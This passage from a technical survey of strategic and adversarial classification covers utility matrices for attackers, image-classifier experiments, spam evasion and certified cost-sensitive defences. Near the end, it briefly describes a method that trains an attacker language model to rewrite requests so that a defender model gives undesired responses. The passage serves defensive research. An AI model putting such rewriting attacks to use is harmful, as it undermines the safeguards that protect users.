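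These conditions are demanding. If luck always plays some part in repayment, no amount of savings guarantees repayment, and the zero-error result no longer applies. For that case, *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* splits the cross-entropy loss, measured after people have moved, into two parts. One comes from relying on relationships that change when people respond, and the other from ignoring features that would have helped predict the outcome. A causal classifier avoids the first but not the second, so it does better when people move a lot and the ignored features carry little extra information. The experiments used only synthetic data, where the researchers knew which features were causal. A real lender would have to find that out first, and if it wrongly treated a non-causal feature as causal, applicants with large budgets would be best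 able to exploit the mistake.

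## Experiments with attackers who have goals

A lender may misjudge how much applicants can change their features, but it knows that they want a loan. Someone defending an image classifier often doesn't know what attackers want, and adversarial training prepares for every goal they could have. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested how much accuracy a learner can regain with some knowledge of attackers' goals, for example that they want an animal to be classified as a vehicle.

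### Writing down what an attacker wants

A utility matrix u describes an opponent's aims. Its entry u(y, j) is what the opponent gains when an input with true label y receives the label j. Given a classifier h, the opponent moves from x to the point z in N(x) with the highest u(y, h(z)). With two labels, the matrix has four entries, and the earlier examples correspond to these values:

| Opponent | Negative accepted | Negative rejected | Positive accepted | Positive rejected |
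|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who wants any error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spammer, with honest senders who never move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan applicant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner rarely knows the exact matrix, so it specifies a set U of plausible ones. If x_u is the reply of an opponent with matrix u, strategic training seeks

min over θ of E[ max { L(θ; x_u, y) : u in U } ].

The procedure is the same as in adversarial training, except that the attack pursues a goal from U.

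If U contains every possible matrix, strategic training becomes adversarial training. U then includes the matrix that gives 0 for the correct label and 1 for every wrong one, and an opponent with this matrix causes an error whenever a reachable point allows it. No other opponent can do more harm, so the other matrices in U have no effect. As with sets of costs, a guarantee for a set of aims covers every subset.

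Knowing an attacker's aims helps little when there are only two labels. If the attacker gains nothing from the correct label, then for each class it either wants the one wrong label or has no reason to move. The only possible problems are then ordinary learning, robust learning, and learning when attacks come from only one class. With ten labels there are 90 possible mistakes, and an attacker may care about only a few of them.

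### When the ordering of errors holds

Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that strategic error lies between the other two:

clean error ≤ strategic error ≤ adversarial error.

The right-hand inequality always holds, since no opponent can do more harm than one who wants any error.

The left-hand inequality depends on their assumption that an opponent gains nothing from the correct label. Suppose also that no wrong label is worth less than zero to the opponent. If the classifier already errs on x, the opponent then has no reason to move to a point where the label would be correct. Moving can therefore add errors but not remove them.

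The assumption excludes the standard loan applicant, who may be creditworthy and want to be accepted. In the earlier two-person example, the cut-off of 1.5 made errors only if nobody moved. Rescaling the matrix by subtracting 1 from both entries for positives doesn't help. A correct acceptance is then worth 0 and nobody's behaviour changes, but a wrong rejection is worth −1, so the creditworthy person still moves to avoid it.

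The image experiments therefore leave out the cooperative side of strategic classification. Their attackers differ from ordinary ones only in choosing which errors to cause.

In one group of tests, opponents rank the labels by preference, and Ehrenberg and colleagues note that an attack can then correct an error. Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a frog, and the opponent prefers "dog" to "cat" and "cat" to "frog". If no permitted change produces "dog", the opponent's best move is to make the network recognise the cat.

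### What the image experiments found

Ehrenberg and colleagues trained networks with three architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. They simulated the opponents with projected gradient descent, targeting the labels the opponents wanted.

In the most favourable realistic case, the learner knows only that opponents want to change an image's broad category. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, so an opponent with a cat picture wants the network to classify it as a car, lorry, ship or aeroplane. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network.

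| Training method | Unaltered images | Attackers who want a change of category | Attackers who want any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Strategic training | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Strategic training gives 6.0 points higher accuracy than adversarial training against the attackers it is designed for. Most of this gain, 5.3 points, comes from better accuracy on unaltered images, because the strategically trained network did not have to give up accuracy to prevent a cat from being classified as a dog. The attack lowers accuracy by 11.7 points after strategic training and by 12.4 points after adversarial training, so the two networks withstand a change of category about equally well.

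This result supports the complaint that adversarial training is needlessly conservative when attackers have narrower aims. However, both training methods were tested on the same modest network, and a stronger network may matter more than a better guess about attackers' aims. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies about three quarters of images correctly even when attackers are trying to cause any error.

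The gains are smaller when opponents want to change an image's class within its category, for example from cat to dog. Cats look much more like dogs than like lorries, so a learner that must still prevent cats from passing for dogs faces most of the difficulty of adversarial training. Knowing that nobody wants to turn a cat into a lorry helps it little. The number of excluded mistakes does not explain the difference. Of the 90 possible mistakes on CIFAR-10, 48 change the category and 42 do not, so knowing that attackers want only one kind excludes about half the mistakes in either case. Ehrenberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the value of knowing attackers' aims depends on how those aims relate to the structure of the task.

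At the other extreme, the learner knows the single label that opponents from each class want. In one test, a strategically trained ResNet18 classified 76.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 images correctly under attack, while an ordinarily trained ResNet18 classified 74.1 per cent correctly on unaltered images. If both networks were the best possible, this would contradict the claimed ordering, in which error is lowest on unaltered images.

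There are at least two possible explanations. Training on altered images may have reduced overfitting, in which case the strategically trained network would also do better on unaltered images. The attacks may also have revealed the true class. The formal model lets an attacker leave the image unchanged when it cannot obtain the label it wants, but a gradient attack usually changes the image anyway. If every picture of a cat is pushed towards "lorry" and every picture of a dog towards "ship", a network can learn to recognise the push and infer the true class from it. A failed attack can then lead the network to classify an image correctly that it would otherwise have got wrong. Neither explanation would make it safe to rely on attacks to improve accuracy, especially since an attacker who learned that the attacks revealed the class could stop.

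### When the assumed goal is wrong

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested networks against attackers whose aims differed from those assumed in training. The last column of the table shows the most severe mistake, in which the learner expects attackers to seek a change of category but they accept any error. The strategically trained network then classifies only 33.4 per cent of images correctly, 12.1 percentage points less than the adversarially trained one.

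The strategically trained network's accuracy falls by 40 points, from 73.4 to 33.4 per cent, when attackers may also cause mistakes within a category, turning animals into other animals or vehicles into other vehicles. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by 21.9 points. If all attackers wanted mistakes within a category, the strategically trained network could therefore classify at most about 60 per cent of images correctly, assuming that the simulated attacks came close to the worst ones.

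How much confidence in the aims is enough depends on who the attackers are. Suppose that someone attacks every image, that all errors are equally bad, and that a share q of the attackers want any error while the rest want a change of category. Strategic training is better when

6.0(1 − q) > 12.1q,

which means when q is below about 33 per cent. If half of all images arrive unaltered, its higher clean accuracy raises the limit to about 62 per cent. A learner can therefore benefit from a guess about aims that is often wrong, as long as it cares about average accuracy. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, the average says little about which network to use.

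Attackers may also change their aims in response to the defence. Someone who mildly prefers to pass off a stop sign as a speed limit may settle for another sign if the first attempt fails. Ehrenberg and colleagues included a test in which the attacker knows which target labels the training left undefended. This is the more demanding test for a published classifier, which the attacker can examine before choosing a target. Strategic training is safest when the mistakes it leaves undefended are worthless to the attacker, as when a fraudster gains nothing by making a fraudulent payment look like a different type of fraud.

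The study offers no generalisation theorem, so it does not say how many examples strategic training needs. Part of the gap can be filled from the earlier argument about formulas. If the correct label is worth nothing and no wrong label is worth less, the network makes a strategic error when it errs on x or when

there exists z such that z is in N(x) and h(z) is a wrong label the opponent wants.

A finite table of wanted labels is easy to include in a formula, so the earlier conclusion about strategic and robust losses should extend to this loss, under the same conditions and with the same impractical sample sizes. This is an inference from Filmus and colleagues' results.

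### Spammers, fraudsters and human evaders

Experiments with goal-directed attackers are older than strategic training. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) use a spammer who makes the lowest-effort change that gets a message through. This spammer is much like the one in the 2004 model of Dalvi and colleagues, but has a fixed budget.

Li and Vorobeychik called it overly conservative to assume that the attacker maximises the defender's loss, particularly when the defender uses a substitute such as the hinge loss. An attacker who maximises the hinge loss has a reason to keep altering a message that already gets through, but a spammer does not. In their tests on spam, a classifier optimised against the goal-directed spammer significantly outperformed standard classifiers and Brückner and Scheffer's earlier method. The comparison favoured the new method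 because the test attackers followed the same model that the classifier was optimised against.

The retraining procedure of Li and colleagues, which adds each attacker's replies to the training data until no new ones appear, also works with more than two labels. They tested it on MNIST by treating the digits 1 and 4 as malicious and assuming that attackers wanted the classifier to read them as 2 or 7. These assumptions amount to a utility matrix with gains only where the rows for 1 and 4 meet the columns for 2 and 7. The retrained classifiers were almost perfectly accurate under these attacks, but MNIST is an easy dataset and the attackers wanted only four of the 90 possible mistakes.

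Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants were much less successful than the simulated attackers, and Li and colleagues concluded that automated attacks probably overestimate the danger in many settings. Retraining the filter on a model of the participants' behavior still made it considerably more robust to their actual attempts.

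Ten emails is a small sample, and a professional spammer would have more practice and stronger incentives than a volunteer. Still, the experiment distinguishes two ways adversarial training can be too pessimistic. The attacker may want to cause fewer errors than the training assumes, or may be worse at causing them. Ehrenberg and colleagues studied the first case. Their simulated attackers had narrower aims but searched for changes as systematically as any other gradient attack.

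A matrix over labels also cannot express every difference in what attackers want. Two fraudulent payments have the same true label, but hiding a £10,000 payment is worth more than hiding a £10 one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) allows the value of success to vary between examples and gives attackers a financial budget. It argues that defences designed for images do not transfer directly to such data, because a fraudster cares about what a change costs rather than whether anyone can see it. This attacker resembles the person in Sundaram and colleagues' model, where the preference r can differ even between people with identical features and labels.

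### Errors that matter to the defender

A defender who knows little about attackers may still know which errors would be most harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes these harms with a cost matrix, which has the same rows and columns as a utility matrix but records the defender's losses. The two matrices can differ. For a clinic, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is a very serious error even if no attacker wants it.

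Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, give guarantees for such cases that do not depend on simulating an attack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

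(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the most likely harmful class. Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct class has probability 0.70, a harmless mistake has 0.25 and a harmful one has 0.05. The usual guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.30, but the guarantee against the harmful mistake extends to 0.54. The network needs no retraining, because the only difference is that the guarantee rules out fewer kinds of mistake.

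Training for the costly mistakes increases the benefit. For one CIFAR-10 class, Xin and colleagues certified 54.8 per cent of images against all mistakes at a perturbation length of 0.5, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best standard method. When only one mistake mattered, they certified 92.4 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent. Overall accuracy did not fall in either case. They report results for classes on which ordinary networks perform poorly, where there is more room for improvement.

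They also trained a classifier for photographs of skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It found 41.3 per cent of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0 per cent for the best standard robust method, at about the same overall accuracy. It still missed more than half of them, so even with this weighting it was not good enough to rely on.

These guarantees cover every attack within the stated length, including those not yet invented, but exclude mistakes with a cost of zero. An error in the cost matrix therefore has much the same effect as an error in the assumed aims.

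### Goals the learner does not know

More recently, researchers have looked for predictors that remain reliable across many possible goals. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) consider a learner who knows which features people can change but may not know why they would. Their example is an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who want a lower premium can add safety features or choose another colour, but only the safety features reduce the risk.

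If the insurer uses only the direct causes of the outcome, customers cannot mislead it by changing anything else. Suppose the outcome equals a function of these causes plus independent noise with mean zero, and the insurer measures its loss by squared error. Then the best predictor based on the causes has an average loss equal to the variance of the noise, whatever customers change or want.

Using only causes can discard useful information. In medicine, for example, a disease may affect a laboratory result that the patient cannot alter. Kühne and colleagues therefore use a larger set of features, the stable blanket. This set retains as much information about the outcome as possible while keeping the relationship between the features and the outcome the same under every permitted change. They prove that, for two common classes of goals, predictors based on the stable blanket are never worse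 for the learner than those based on the causes alone.

They also bound the learner's loss by the worst case over all permitted changes, which doesn't require knowing people's goals. But the predictor that minimises this bound may be far from the best one for people's actual goals. Using robust error to bound strategic error has the same weakness.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two language models together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker's goal is to get an undesired response by rewriting a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent. The defender should answer harmful requests with safe, related information and help with harmless ones. The two models have separate rewards, so their game need not be zero-sum, unlike the game in Self-RedTeam, an earlier method.

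Separate rewards do not make this attacker a strategic user, because it also rewrites harmless requests so that the defender will handle them badly. A person with a harmless question would rewrite it until the model answered. The attacker therefore tries to cause the wrong outcome for both kinds of request, like the attacker in the first row of the earlier table of utilities. Training against it should make the defender less sensitive to wording, but it does not use the fact that honest users will try to make themselves understood.

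Multi-agent learning offers a more extreme case of an opponent acting against its own interests. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) considers games in which both players can gain. An adversary trained only to minimise its partner's reward may choose an action that ruins the outcome for both, which the paper calls self-sabotage. If no reply can do well against that action, the partner learns nothing useful. A creditworthy applicant who lowered their own credit score to be refused a loan would also be sabotaging themselves, and a lender who minimises the robust loss has to prepare for such applicants.
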